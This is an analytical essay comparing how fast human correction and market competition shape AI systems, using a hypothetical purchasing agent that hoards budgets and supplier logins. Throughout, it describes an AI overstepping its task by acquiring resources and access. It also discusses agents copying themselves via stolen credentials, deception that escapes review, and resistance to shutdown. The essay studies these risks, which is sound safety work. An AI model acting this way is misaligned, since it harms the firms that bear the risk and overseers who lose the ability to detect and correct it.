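# Human Correction and Competitive Selection of AI Systems: Which Works Faster?

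## The two selection processes and how to compare their speeds

People withdraw, retrain or restrict artificial intelligence (AI) systems that misbehave. Meanwhile, competition spreads whichever systems attract the most users, money and computing power. The two processes often agree, since a system that makes serious mistakes tends to lose both its customers and its developer's support. But if a system does better in the market because it gathers money, access or influence beyond what its work requires, competition will spread that behaviour while people try to remove it, and the outcome will depend partly on which process is faster. No study has yet measured the two processes working against each other. The available evidence mostly concerns one speed or the other and comes from evolutionary theory, experiments, records of withdrawals and regulation, and older cases such as computer worms.

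Corrective selection is the process in which people remove, retrain or restrict AI systems because of behaviour they do not want. Competitive selection is the spread of AI systems that win more users, revenue, computing power or copies than their rivals. Both depend largely on human decisions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) counts selection by the people who deploy and use AI agents among the sources of undesirable behaviour. The two processes differ in the reason for the decision. A firm takes part in competitive selection if it cancels a subscription because a rival product costs less, and in corrective selection if it cancels because the product moved money without permission. Many cancellations happen for both kinds of reason, so a count of withdrawn products will overstate correction unless it also records why each one was withdrawn.

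Acquisitive behaviour means gathering money, access, computing power, copies or influence beyond what the assigned task needs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a related idea, "self-directed" systems, which put all their resources into their own replication and none into a service for humans. People in the model can limit these systems' deployment, computing resources or further training. An acquisitive agent, by contrast, can still provide good service. It may complete every job correctly and still collect far more access than the jobs need, and a customer who looks only at the completed jobs will see nothing wrong.

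### A purchasing agent in two variants

Suppose a software vendor sells an AI agent that handles purchasing for other companies. An agent here is a language model together with software that lets it act, e.g., by comparing quotes, placing orders and paying invoices. The vendor's agent exists in two variants. A variant is a version of a model, its instructions or its surrounding software that behaves differently from other versions and that somebody can copy.

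The task-bound variant requests the budget an order requires, returns what is left, and gives up its login to the supplier's system when the order closes. The accumulating variant fills the same orders but requests more budget than it needs, holds the remainder in reserve, and keeps its logins, so over time it has standing access to dozens of supplier accounts.

An office manager who orders forty laptops through the accumulating variant may well receive them two days sooner, because the money and the login are already in place. The manager is pleased and recommends the product. But the finance department has cash sitting idle, and the security team does not know how many open accounts an intruder could reach through a single agent. The variant's commercial success depends on whether the person choosing the software thinks the convenience outweighs these drawbacks.

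### Three conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal spread), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so the argument covers cultural copying as well as genetic inheritance. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with surplus food undergo selection if one divides sooner. By the same reasoning, competitive selection can change the mix of AI systems in a growing market even if no product loses customers.

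The purchasing agents vary by construction. Whether they meet the inheritance condition depends on where the habit of keeping logins is stored. If it is in a written instruction, everyone who copies the instruction file copies the habit. If it is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, a developer who builds the next model from this one may pass it on. If it arose in one odd session and disappeared when the session closed, nothing inherits it. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, notes that biologists still dispute how general Lewontin's conditions are, but he keeps the requirement of reliable copying. If offspring often lose a trait, the make-up of the population fluctuates and never settles on that trait.

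The accumulating variant spreads more than other variants only if more customers install it or each customer runs more copies of it. Selection favours accumulation itself only if accumulating is part of the reason for that spread. If the variant also runs on a cheaper model, for example, it might spread on price alone, and the hoarding of logins would spread with it. An outside observer would see the same rise in idle budgets, but the vendor could switch off the accumulating without losing a sale.

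An advantage also depends on the setting. Lewontin describes experiments in which RNA molecules multiplied in a test tube. With an inhibiting chemical present, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes, but without the chemical both doubled every minute. Standing access would likewise save days in a company whose managers approve each login by hand, but no time in one that grants logins immediately.

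Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that AI systems in general fit the three conditions, since developers build new models on their most successful ones and rivals imitate those. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) is more guarded. It treats whole trained models as the units of selection, with inheritance through retraining, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and distillation (training one model to imitate another). Its mathematics relies on assumptions that suit controlled experiments better than commercial markets, and they fail if, for example, an engineer changes what counts as success. Corrective selection arguably makes that change, so a model of competition alone will describe the market badly whenever people are intervening in it.

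A trait can also become common without any selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares natural selection, in which inherited behaviour stays fixed and better-adapted individuals multiply, with inherited learning, in which individuals improve and pass the improvement on. In that comparison, selection can take arbitrarily long if the favoured behaviour starts out rare, whereas the time learning takes does not depend on the starting share. If every purchasing agent keeps a memory file, and the files come to record how much time old logins save, hoarding could go from rare to widespread within a week without any customer changing product. Strictly, this is not competitive selection, but people would have just as many copies to correct.

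### Levels of copying

The generation time is the time between one round of copying or replacement and the next. It can be seconds or years, depending on what one counts as an AI system.

| Level | What passes to the next copy | Rough generation time | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training methods, release rules, business model | Years | Former staff start a rival vendor on the same plan |
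| Model families | Weights, data, training recipe | Months to a year | The vendor moves its agent to the next model release |
| Fine-tuned versions | Adjusted weights | Days to months | The vendor trains the model further on purchasing records |
| Instructions and surrounding software | Text, code, tools, permissions | Hours to weeks | One customer borrows another's set-up |
| Running copies | All of the above, sometimes with memory | Seconds to hours | A company starts fifty more agents at the end of the quarter |

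The figure for model families follows Lo and Zhao's coevolution model. Lo and Zhao define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, and estimate that one human generation spans 25 to 120 such cycles. The other figures are order-of-magnitude estimates and will vary between firms. The lower levels are fast mainly because copying software is cheap. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the cost of one training run over millions of running copies.

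Even at a single level, the population can be counted in different ways. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) counts active systems, so a controller and its subagents are one unit when they act as one system. Lo and Zhao count fixed amounts of computing power, so one large deployed model is many units. If the vendor replaced a hundred small agents with one large agent that used the same total computing power, the population would fall by ninety-nine if measured in active systems but stay the same if measured in computing power.

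Comparing the speeds of correction and selection requires specifying the level at which selection acts. The selection advantage, *s*, is how much faster one variant grows than its rival, per day or per generation. Suppose the accumulating variant gains 10% on the task-bound one in each generation, so that the ratio between them doubles in a little over seven generations. That takes about seven weeks if customers copy the agent's instructions every week, but more than three and a half years if the habit passes only from one model release to the next, every six months. A review committee that needs three months to act would act after the ratio had doubled in the first case and before it had doubled in the second, even though *s* is the same in both.

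Lewontin pointed out that fitness in biology is a rate per unit of time, so the strength of selection at each level depends on how quickly things at that level are born and die, and selection among whole populations is nearly always weaker than selection among the individuals in them. The choice of time unit can also change a theoretical result. Lo and Zhao derive an upper limit on how much human-serving behaviour can survive if its only reward is human help after breakdowns, and they caution that this limit depends on how a generation is defined.

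Selection can also act in opposite directions at different levels. Lewontin's example is the *t* gene in house mice. In males with one copy, about 85% of the effective sperm carry the gene, instead of the usual half. Males with two copies are sterile, and a small group left with only sterile males dies out. Selection therefore favors the gene among sperm but acts against it among mice and among groups of mice. The accumulating variant might similarly become more common among the running copies inside each company, because it gets orders through, while the companies that rely on it lose money and the vendor loses contracts.

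Correction has to act at the level at which copies inherit the trait. Shutting down one running agent achieves little if the next one starts from the same instruction file, and rewriting that file does little when the habit comes from the weights.

### The correction delay

The correction delay is the time from the start of unwanted behaviour to its removal from all running copies of the system, including any time before anyone notices the behaviour. It has five stages: noticing the behaviour, tracing its cause, deciding how to respond, acting, and extending the correction to every copy.

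In the purchasing case, an accountant might notice the idle budgets at the end of the month, twenty days after they began to build up. Tracing the cause takes five days, because staff first suspect a careless employee and find the problem in the agent's instructions only after comparing logs. The vendor's review group meets weekly, which adds seven days. Engineers take two days to write and test new instructions, and an automatic update delivers them to every copy on the vendor's servers by the next day. That makes thirty-five days, or five rounds of copying if customers share instructions weekly. But one customer has the old instructions on its own server, where they run for another forty days, so the full correction delay is seventy-five days.

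An automatic monitor that flagged the budgets within the hour would save almost twenty of those days but would not shorten the forty-day tail. Where customers can download a model and run it themselves, the last stage may never end, because the developer cannot reach their copies. It is therefore useful to record both the delay and the removal share, *d*, the fraction of the unwanted variant that one round of correction eliminates. If ninety of a hundred copies run on the vendor's servers, the update has a removal share of 0.9, and new copies can be made from the ten that remain.

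The stages can come in a different order. A nervous customer can switch the agent off first and trace the cause afterwards, which shortens the delay but stops purchasing for some days. If the variant was acquisitive, the budgets it reserved and the logins it left open remain after it is gone, until somebody cancels them. A replacement agent that takes over the same accounts also gets this standing access.

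People can also correct a model before release by using a release gate, a check that the model must pass before its developer deploys it. A gate that catches the accumulating variant in testing stops it while there is only one copy to change and no customer depends on it. But the gate delays every version that goes through it, including the harmless ones, and this is a disadvantage for a vendor under competitive pressure. A gate can also miss problems. A two-day test with an imaginary budget may never show a habit that develops over weeks of real orders, and a gate for models does not examine the instructions that a customer writes afterwards. Anything the gate misses has to be corrected after release. A record of how fast a developer withdraws bad products leaves out the versions that it stopped in testing, which may have been more numerous.

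### Speed of action and speed of spread

A variant of an AI agent gains share only when somebody installs, copies or keeps more of it than of its rivals. An agent can take a thousand actions a minute without this happening, so the fact that AI agents act much faster than people does not by itself show that their traits spread faster than people can respond.

Philosophers of biology call these two roles the replicator and the interactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes replicators as things that produce copies of themselves. Interactors, a term David Hull introduced, deal directly with their surroundings, which causes some replicators to be copied more than others. The running purchasing agent is the interactor, and the instruction file or set of weights behind it serves as the replicator, although people currently do most of the copying.

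A recent case shows how far the two speeds can diverge. Lo and Zhao, in their paper on adaptation, recount OpenAI's statement that roughly 10,000 agents working at once reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, in about 88 hours. None of that activity, by itself, brought the underlying model another customer or passed its traits to a successor. The reverse also occurs. If a popular website offers the accumulating variant's instructions as a free template, they could reach five thousand companies in a day, even though each company's agent places one order a week.

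An agent's speed of action affects how much damage it can do before anyone stops it. At a thousand actions a minute, one agent takes about fifty million actions during a correction delay of thirty-five days. The number of copies the correction must then reach depends on how fast the agent spreads.

The distinction between acting fast and spreading fast weakens as systems acquire reproductive autonomy, the ability to get themselves copied without a human decision. *Ecology of AI Agents* lists several routes, including using stolen access credentials, obtaining computing power to run a freely available model, and recruiting AI systems that are already running. For an agent that can use one of these routes, a round of copying takes about as long as the actions involved, so acting faster means spreading faster. Much of what these routes require is money and working logins, which the accumulating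 variant stockpiles.

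## Theories of who selects AI systems

While people still do most of the copying of AI systems, the traits that spread depend on what those people want and how freely they can choose. Since 2023, AI researchers, philosophers and biologists have disagreed about whether human choice will keep acquisitive behaviour rare. They argue mostly about the direction of selection, but each position also relies on assumptions about speed that its supporters seldom state.

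### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. The term covers far more than acquisitive behaviour. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless often counts as selfish. Acquisitive behaviour can also hinder propagation. Hendrycks notes that an agent that hoards power may spread less than one that spends its resources on creating other agents. For example, a purchasing agent might tie up so much of a company's budget that the company cannot pay for a second copy of the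 agent.

Hendrycks uses Lewontin's conditions to argue that natural selection will operate on AI, as he does in the overview with Mazeika and Woodside. He adds that companies create variation when they adapt agents to different tasks, and that even a model trained from scratch inherits from earlier ones, because developers reuse successful architectures and data. The systems that spread fastest are not necessarily the ones that work best. An agent may spread because it merely appears useful, or because a firm relies on it so heavily in daily operations that nobody dares to switch it off.

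Hendrycks supports the claim about selfishness with examples from biology and an argument about constraints. Lions kill the cubs of rival males, and cuckoos leave other birds to raise their young. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less constrained agent should generally do better. The argument about constraints depends on how well correction works. Hendrycks's own example includes an agent that risks getting caught only if the fines do not exceed the profits. If customers or regulators caught such agents quickly and imposed large enough losses on them, the extra options would be worth little.

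In his account, the two premises reinforce each other because selfish agents weaken human control, which leaves more room for selfishness. He also says the argument would fail if global coordination were strong enough to prevent the competition.

### Generations and calendar time

Hendrycks claims that evolution depends on the number of generations, not calendar time. In a story he labels hypothetical, several AI generations pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. Outside the story, he says that a transformation that takes thousands of years in nature could take AIs a year. He gives no calculation for these rates.

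The number of generations does not by itself determine how much a population changes. Hendrycks cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result from population genetics, to argue that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation available. If a vendor started and stopped a thousand identical purchasing agents in an hour, nothing would have evolved. For evolution to be that fast, something has to alter the copies and something has to choose among them at the same pace. If an office manager chooses, a generation lasts as long as the manager takes to decide. Generations of a few minutes therefore occur only after people have stopped approving each new version, so generations that short cannot explain why people stopped.

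One of Hendrycks's examples, web browsers, involves much slower change. He writes that browsers change weekly through bug fixes and more substantially from year to year. Microsoft required Internet Explorer for certain websites and prevented users from removing it, but people abandoned it because it was slow, unstable and open to attack, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Hendrycks uses the case to show that evolution happens outside biology. Customers also got rid of an entrenched product that served them badly, although it took years.

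### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen asked why he had not built a model, since evolutionary biology and economics have many. Cowen thought any such model should include the fact that people will "reproduce and recommend those AIs that please them", as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some people may want a ruthless assistant, but Cowen doubted that most do.

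He also wanted the model to include principal-agent contracts, in which an employer who cannot watch the work gives the worker a reason to do it well. Depending on how the AIs respond to risk, people might get the best possible result from them or have to accept some shirking. If the AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and that kind of AI would die out.

Cowen's request for a model was fair, because a verbal argument cannot establish whether a trait gains 1% or 50% in each generation, or whether correction removes more than that. Lo and Zhao's mathematical models have since met part of that request. But customer satisfaction is a weak safeguard against acquisitive behaviour in particular. The purchasing agent that hoards pleases the office manager because the laptops arrive early, and a contract that rewarded early delivery would reward hoarding. Such contracts also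 work only if the AI values something that people can grant or withhold, and Cowen does not say what that would be.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop the point about human preferences into a fuller theory. They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but object that those conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. They argue that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition to establish that natural selection will occur, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no one chooses with a purpose in mind.

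Boudry and Friederich's main counterexample is dogs. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Current AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other language models. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

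They then ask whether market competition would undo this control. In response, they point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while firms and states competed. Airlines that neglect safety can lose customers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They say such cases depend on strict regulation, liability law and customers who care about safety.

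The comparison with aviation is weaker for acquisitive behaviour than for errors. Plane crashes are widely reported, and the passengers who choose the airline bear the risk. But people outside the security team may never hear about forty open supplier accounts, and the manager who chose the agent benefits while somebody else bears the risk. Aviation also became safer over decades. The comparison shows that competition and safety can go together, but not whether correction could keep pace with a product that customers copy every week.

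Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences themselves. General-purpose AI can fail in too many ways to list, whereas engineers can list the ways a reactor fails, such as a loss of coolant. Developers also do not understand the inner workings of their models. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics, though with occasional accidents, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous.

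### The concession about reproductive autonomy

A domesticated animal goes feral when it escapes and breeds without human control. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could do the same if they copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied, they could begin to evolve by natural selection and compete for computing time and money. Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect many generations of truly Darwinian competition to produce systems that strive for dominance and resist being switched off.

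They qualify the concession by noting that a system outside human control need not evolve blindly. A sufficiently intelligent AI might plan its successors by its own criteria, much as a breeder does. This would be little comfort to the people trying to correct it, because planned change can be faster than blind change and the AI's criteria need not include docility.

How much protection the theory offers therefore depends on how long people control the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry is less confident about that control than the word "domestication" suggests. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he writes that self-replicating AI seems plausibly bound to be released into the wild at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. This assumes that defenders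 adapt about as fast as the systems they fight.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. In the abstract, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating and parasitism, even among very simple replicators. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

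The distinction nearly matches the one between domesticated and feral systems, so the two camps mainly disagree about how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario and how fast it would evolve there. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming" because AI systems could pass on improvements they acquired during use and redesign themselves, whereas organisms wait for useful mutations. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the three also suggest that a language model could predict which function it needs to survive, then find and incorporate the code.

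Boudry and Friederich had argued that borrowing and deliberate redesign make AI development less Darwinian. The two readings are compatible. Deliberate redesign speeds up adaptation, and whoever does the redesigning chooses its direction. This is reassuring when a developer makes the changes and alarming when an unsupervised agent does.

Boudry's essay quotes and answers several of the trio's objections to the domestication view. One is that animal breeders selected for traits such as fur colour and milk, which have no bearing on control, while developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which does. Boudry replies that chess programs far outplay every human and are no harder to control than they used to be. But a chess program acts only on a chessboard, while an AI purchasing agent improves partly by getting more access, which makes it harder to remove.

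Another objection is that thousands of users and hobbyists select among freely available models, so nobody is in charge. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without central direction, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all lineages converge on a single selfish type. This is plausible for taste but less so for time saved. Nearly every purchasing department wants to save time, so separate customers could end up favouring the same hoarding habit.

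The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and keeps versions that do well on tests. The PNAS paper treats it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry says that it is still breeding, because people wrote the tests. He is right that people set the criteria, but that does not guarantee a human response within each generation. An engineer who writes a test and lets the loop run cannot react to a new trait at once, as a breeder who inspects every litter can.

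Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that people will have to judge complex systems by outward behaviour, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. If an agent fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing this, but a million tasks in a day of ordinary use would produce about ten such failures. People would learn of the problem soon after release if the failures were visible, and the damage would depend on how long they took to correct it.

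The trio cite experiments on self-replication as evidence that the threat is near, but they also say that speculation about its timescale calls for restrained confidence. That advice applies to their own side too, since Steels said in the institute's statement that AI development would "probably soon" tap into the power of evolution.

In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle ignores the benefits people give up when they avoid a technology. He also repeats that breeders have always judged animals by what they could see. But he endorses the trio's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they disagree less in practice than their exchange of letters suggests.

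### Variants that go unnoticed

If people remove only the bad behaviour they see, their corrections may favour systems whose bad behaviour goes unseen. Hendrycks illustrates this with Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests. The tests were meant to select for clean cars but selected for cars that passed. He writes that in a large population of AIs, the few able to deceive their operators are less likely to be switched off, so the ability will tend to become more common.

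Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent must already have selfish motives to hide them, so the argument risks being circular if it is meant to explain how selfishness arises. They add that a Darwinian process would need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without ever "triggering an effective countervailing response" from the designers. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

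The charge of circularity is a serious objection to accounts in which a scheming agent recognizes how it is being selected and plays along, but it does not apply to a simpler process in which no agent has a motive to hide anything. Suppose 200 copies of the purchasing agent hoard budgets. In half of them, the idle money appears in one large account that the finance department reviews. In the other half, it happens to be scattered across many small accounts that nobody checks. A review that catches 80% of the visible cases and 10% of the scattered ones leaves 20 visible cases and 90 scattered ones, so the scattered kind rises from half of the hoarding copies to about four fifths.

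The review also cut the total from 200 to 110, so the correction was worth making. The argument about unnoticed variants shows that correction changes which kinds of acquisitive behaviour survive. But correction will fail in the longer run only if the total grows because the remaining copies multiply faster than later reviews remove them.

A gradual build-up might also go unnoticed. If each weekly version of the instructions kept logins open 10% longer than the one before, a login that originally lasted a day would last more than seventeen days after thirty versions. A reviewer who compared each version only with its predecessor would see a small change every time. The countervailing response that Boudry and Friederich expect therefore depends on somebody comparing the latest version with the original, which would show the whole increase.

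Boudry accepts that evolution can produce deception without any intention, but he thinks that current conditions work against it, because laboratories retrain models that deceive and newer models score better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Better scores could mean that the models have improved, or that developers have kept the versions that behave well when tested. He also argues that whether a deployed model deceives anyone does not affect its future propagation. This is true of a single conversation, but if a developer builds the next version from one that passed review, any deception that went unnoticed affected what was copied. Boudry requires this kind of feedback before he will call something deception in the biological sense.

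### Selectors under competition

The domestication view also assumes that the breeders can act on their preferences, but Hendrycks argues in an appendix that they often cannot. People who nominally control AI choose what keeps them competitive, so he treats most of their choices as products of competition. Someone who selects against selfishness may end up with a less successful agent while rivals keep building selfish ones. Once an agent is part of a company's operations, it may be too late to select against its traits.

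The vendor of the purchasing agent faces this problem. If it withdraws the accumulating variant and its competitors do not, some customers will leave for a product that still delivers two days sooner. The vendor may therefore keep selling the variant even if it knows about the hoarding and dislikes it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can lead to results that no participant wanted, and they rely on regulation, liability and customers' preferences to prevent this. For example, a rule might make vendors pay for break-ins through accounts their purchasing agents left open, which would remove much of the variant's advantage for all vendors at once.

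*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that these safeguards will weaken. On this account, economies and states have served people partly because they needed human labour and cooperation. As AI takes over more of the work, people lose some of their leverage, and competition penalises those who refuse to hand over tasks. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Applied to domestication, the argument implies that people could keep their formal right to select AI systems while the decisions reflect their wishes less and less. The correction delay might then grow even if the technical means of removing a system improved. The argument describes the direction of change, but it is an open question whether that change will outpace the reforms meant to counter it.

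### Assumptions about speed

Hendrycks writes that anyone who considers the intensity of natural selection low must show that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents, and that there will be little competition. This list omits human correction, which could keep unwanted variants from spreading even under intense selection if people removed them faster than they multiplied. His conclusion requires that the advantage of selfish systems outweigh whatever people remove.

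Boudry and Friederich have to assume that people notice a harmful trend and respond effectively before it has gone far. Boudry also assumes that a drive for dominance would take a very long time to evolve. He mentions thousands of generations of blind selection in one essay and millions of rounds in the other, but doesn't derive either number. How reassuring these numbers are depends on how long each generation lasts.

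| Generation time | 1,000 generations | 1,000,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| One hour | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| One week | 19 years | 19,000 years |
| Six months | 500 years | 500,000 years |

Even for the smaller number of generations, the danger is centuries away if a new model comes out every six months. But systems that copy and alter themselves every hour would reach it in six weeks, less than the seventy-five days it took to fully correct the purchasing agent. Acquisitive behaviour might also need far fewer generations than a general drive for dominance, since a single line in an instruction file can produce it.

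Researchers would need measurements, not more argument, to determine how large an advantage hoarding gives, what fraction of it people notice, and how many rounds of copying pass between human decisions. In a second letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) similarly argue that regulators cannot apply the breeder and ecosystem categories until someone turns them into measurable thresholds. They propose checking whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts and memories persist, what alters them, what selects among them, and what the system can reach, such as cloud computing or a company's internal processes. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, which trace each set of instructions, tools and memories to the version it came from. Without such records, a vendor that finds the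 same hoarding habit at forty companies cannot tell whether it arose forty times or spread from a single file.

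## Models of how fast a trait spreads and how fast it can be removed

In a simple model, three numbers determine whether an unwanted variant of an AI agent spreads or dies out: its advantage over its rival, the fraction of its copies that people remove each time they act, and the time between removals. No study has measured all three together for a commercial AI system. Such models can still show how quickly people would have to act against a variant with a given advantage, and what would make their corrections stop working.

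### The selection equation

Suppose the number of accumulating purchasing agents grows by 8% a day and the number of task-bound ones by 3% a day, both compounding continuously. After *t* days, the accumulating agents have multiplied by e^(0.08*t*) and the task-bound ones by e^(0.03*t*), where e is about 2.718. The ratio of accumulating to task-bound agents has multiplied by e^(0.05*t*). In general, the ratio of two variants grows as e^(*st*), where the selection advantage *s* is the difference between their growth rates. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* derives the same formula for two lines of cancer cells, provided that both grow exponentially and do not interact.

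If the accumulating variant has a share *p* of all copies, the ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). The time it takes to go from a share *p*₀ to a share *p*₁ is therefore

time = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))]

where ln is the natural logarithm. With an advantage of 5% per generation, the variant needs about 92 generations to go from 1% of copies to 50%. If the habit passes only from one model release to the next, and releases come every seven weeks, this takes over twelve years. If customers' systems copy one another's instructions every hour, it takes less than four days. (If the 5% is added once per generation and does not compound continuously, the answer is 94 generations.)

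Multiplying an advantage per hour or per day by the generation time gives the advantage per generation. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* gives this conversion for comparing organisms with very different generation times, such as bacteria and roundworms.

A very low starting share delays a variant less than one might expect. At 5% per generation, a variant takes 92 generations to grow from one copy in ten thousand to one in a hundred, and about as long again to reach a majority. A survey of a hundred agents would probably miss it for most of the first 92 generations.

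Growth is also less regular than the equation implies. In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, random shocks, such as a failure of shared hardware, can hit every copy of a lineage at once. They prove that the equation still holds on average. Over *k* generations, the effect of the advantage grows in proportion to *k*, while the effect of luck grows only in proportion to the square root of *k*, so luck can decide a short contest but rarely a long one.

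### Correction in rounds

The equation can be extended to include correction. The extension here is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that every *T* days, people remove a fraction *d* of the unwanted copies. Between rounds, the ratio of unwanted to wanted copies multiplies by e^(*sT*), and each round multiplies it by 1 − *d*. The unwanted variant loses ground only if the product of these two factors is below one, which means that

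*sT* < ln[1/(1 − *d*)]

| Copies removed per round | Longest interval if *s* is 1% a day | If *s* is 5% a day | If *s* is 5% an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 days | 14 days | 14 hours |
| 90% | 230 days | 46 days | 46 hours |
| 99% | 461 days | 92 days | 92 hours |

The purchasing vendor's update reached 90% of copies after 35 days. That is fast enough if the accumulating variant has an advantage of 5% a day. The ratio of accumulating to task-bound copies grows almost sixfold while the vendor investigates, and the update then cuts it to a tenth, leaving it at 58% of its starting value. If the advantage is 5% an hour, the accumulating variant goes from 1% of copies to half in under four days and to 99% in under eight. The update arrives almost four weeks later, when hardly any customers still use the task-bound product.

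Removing 99% of copies instead of 90% doubles the time people can allow between rounds of removal. Halving the trait's advantage also doubles that time, and may be easier. For example, if a company starts granting logins immediately, an agent that accumulates logins no longer saves its office manager two days. If the agent's advantage falls to zero, even slow removal will eventually work, as long as it is regular.

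The condition concerns the variant's share of copies, which can fall while the number of copies rises. If accumulating copies grow by 8% a day and task-bound copies by 3%, removing half of the accumulating copies every ten days lowers their ratio to the task-bound ones by 18% per round. But their number still grows by 11% per round, because the whole market is expanding. To reduce that number, people would have to remove half of them at least every eight days. A security team worried about open supplier accounts needs this stricter standard.

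In the calculation, removed copies disappear and nothing replaces them. Correction works better than this if customers install the task-bound version instead, especially once the unwanted variant is common. If they reinstall the old instructions from a backup, the true removal share is lower than the share the vendor records.

### When the remaining copies are harder to find

The removal share will probably fall from round to round, because people find the obvious cases first. Of the 200 hoarding copies in the earlier example, suppose half keep idle money in one visible account and half scatter it across many small ones. If each review catches 80% of the visible cases and 10% of the scattered ones, the first review removes 45% of the hoarding copies, the second removes 23% of those left, and the third removes 13% of those left after that. The share keeps falling towards 10%.

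With an advantage of 5% a day, the share removed at the first review would allow up to twelve days between reviews. By the third review the limit is under three days, and it eventually settles at about two. If the company holds weekly reviews and the number of task-bound copies stays constant, the first five reviews leave 110, 121, 148, 188 and 240 hoarding copies. Within a month there are more hoarding copies than at the start, although a manager who judged the programme by its first review would think weekly reviews were more than enough.

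After the third review, fewer than two of the 148 remaining copies are of the visible kind, so catching 99% of those instead of 80% would make almost no difference in the long run. If reviews caught 40% of the scattered copies instead of 10%, the longest workable gap between reviews would rise to about ten days, and weekly reviews would succeed. Correction has to be fast enough for the kind of copy that is hardest to find, as long as that kind still has an advantage.

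That proviso matters because the things that make an agent hard to detect may also make it less competitive. An agent that scatters its reserves over fifty accounts may take longer to assemble the money for an order. If this reduced its advantage from 5% to 1% a day, weekly reviews that caught only 10% of such agents would be enough to stop the trait from spreading.

### When unwanted variants keep arriving

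Even when removal is faster than spread, the unwanted variant may never disappear. Engineers rewrite instructions, customers adjust settings, and some of these changes will produce hoarding again. Suppose that 0.1% of the task-bound copies turn into accumulating ones each day (the arrival rate, *m*) and that people remove 10% of the accumulating copies each day (the removal rate, *c*). Removing half of them every week comes to about the same. If the variant's advantage is 5% a day, its share settles near

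*m*/(*c* − *s*) = 0.1% / (10% − 5%) = 2%

Correction is faster than selection here, since every lineage of hoarding copies shrinks. But new hoarding agents arrive each day and replace the ones people removed, so one agent in fifty is hoarding at any time.

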